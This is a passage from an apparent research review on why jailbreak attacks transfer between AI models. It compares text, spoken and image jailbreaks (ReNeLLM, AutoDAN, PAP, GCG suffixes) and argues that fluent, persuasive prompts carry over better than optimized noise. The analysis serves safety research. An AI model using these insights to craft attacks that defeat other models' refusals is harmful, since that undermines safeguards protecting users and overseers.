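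The researchers conclude that ReNeLLM transfers poorly to speech because its formatting doesn't survive being read aloud. That is plausible, but the divergence doesn't predict the size of the loss well. On this model, ReNeLLM lost 0.26 points, almost the same as AutoDAN-Turbo, despite a divergence 15 times as large. When spoken ReNeLLM prompts were transferred, about 97% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but the mean score was only 0.48, so many of the answers must have been vague or off the point.

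### Why do the spoken results conflict?

The gap between 9.1% and a mean score of 0.71 has several likely causes. The number of tries doesn't explain it, because the study with the lower figure allowed ten.

Newer models probably account for part of it. Chen and colleagues tested Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, which date from 2023 and 2024, while all the open targets in *The Alignment Curse* date from 2025. A model that understands long or complicated speech better will also follow a spoken jailbreak better. But age can't be the whole explanation. Qwen2-Audio barely responded to the hand-written prompts in the first study, yet complied with 69% of the spoken AutoDAN prompts in GRM. InteractiveOmni, one of the 2025 models, scored only 0.40 on transferred PAP prompts as speech, compared with 0.82 as text. *The Alignment Curse* estimates that this model's internal states for speech and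 text differ widely, so a recent model doesn't necessarily treat the two alike.

Length is the better-documented cause because Chen and colleagues measured it. A prompt that runs past the encoder's window can't work. A persuasive rewrite of a single request can be much shorter than a role-play script or a set of example conversations, so it would be more likely to fit.

The remaining cause is how much of a prompt is lost when it is spoken. Persuasion prompts rely on sentences that a synthesizer can pronounce and a model can understand. A GCG suffix depends on exact tokens and ReNeLLM depends partly on layout, both of which can be lost in speech. The order of the results is consistent with this explanation, with fluent prompts losing the least.

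### Images as a third case

As with audio, an attacker can change images by tiny amounts, and an encoder and adapter process them before they reach the language model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* studies more than 40 models with different vision encoders, language backbones and training data. The researchers optimized universal image jailbreaks, each intended to work with many different requests, and found it very difficult to make any that transferred broadly.

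They suggest that an image may give the optimizer too many degrees of freedom. The comparison of 300 bits with 480,000 supports the same argument for audio. But degrees of freedom alone can't explain the failures, because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, which also take continuous inputs. Some noises that disrupt speech recognizers transfer too. Those attacks only need to cause a mistake, which is easier than producing a particular kind of answer.

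Continuous inputs can therefore transfer when the task is easy enough, and text can fail to transfer on hard tasks. Audio and image jailbreaks have the same structural problem, so the low transfer rates for audio are less likely to come from something peculiar to sound.

### Audio against text, or meaning against noise?

The evidence suggests that whether an input is meaningful matters more than whether it is text or audio. Among inputs that look or sound like nonsense, text has no clear advantage over audio when each attack has a single source and a single try. Among spoken inputs, fluent prompts far outperform suffixes on the same models in GRM, and persuasive speech keeps most of its effect when used on a different model.

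A likely reason is that models with different weights still interpret ordinary language similarly, so a persuasive argument for answering a request means roughly the same thing to each of them. The argument may also make the request seem less harmful, making refusal less likely. By contrast, if an optimized change in the audio doesn't affect a new target, only the plain harmful request is left, and the target will probably refuse it.

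Fluent and meaningless attacks also differ in how researchers make them, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency. PAP rewrites the whole request without using gradients, while GCG keeps the request and adds a suffix. AutoDAN comes closest to separating fluency from method because it optimizes readable text, but the source model for its prompts in GRM is unclear.

The boundary isn't sharp either. A text suffix contains fragments with some meaning, which may be why it occasionally transfers well, and the optimized sounds in "I am bad" contained toxic phrases that Whisper could detect. The medium still matters in practice, because a jailbreak that is persuasive as text can be too long for audio or impossible to pronounce.
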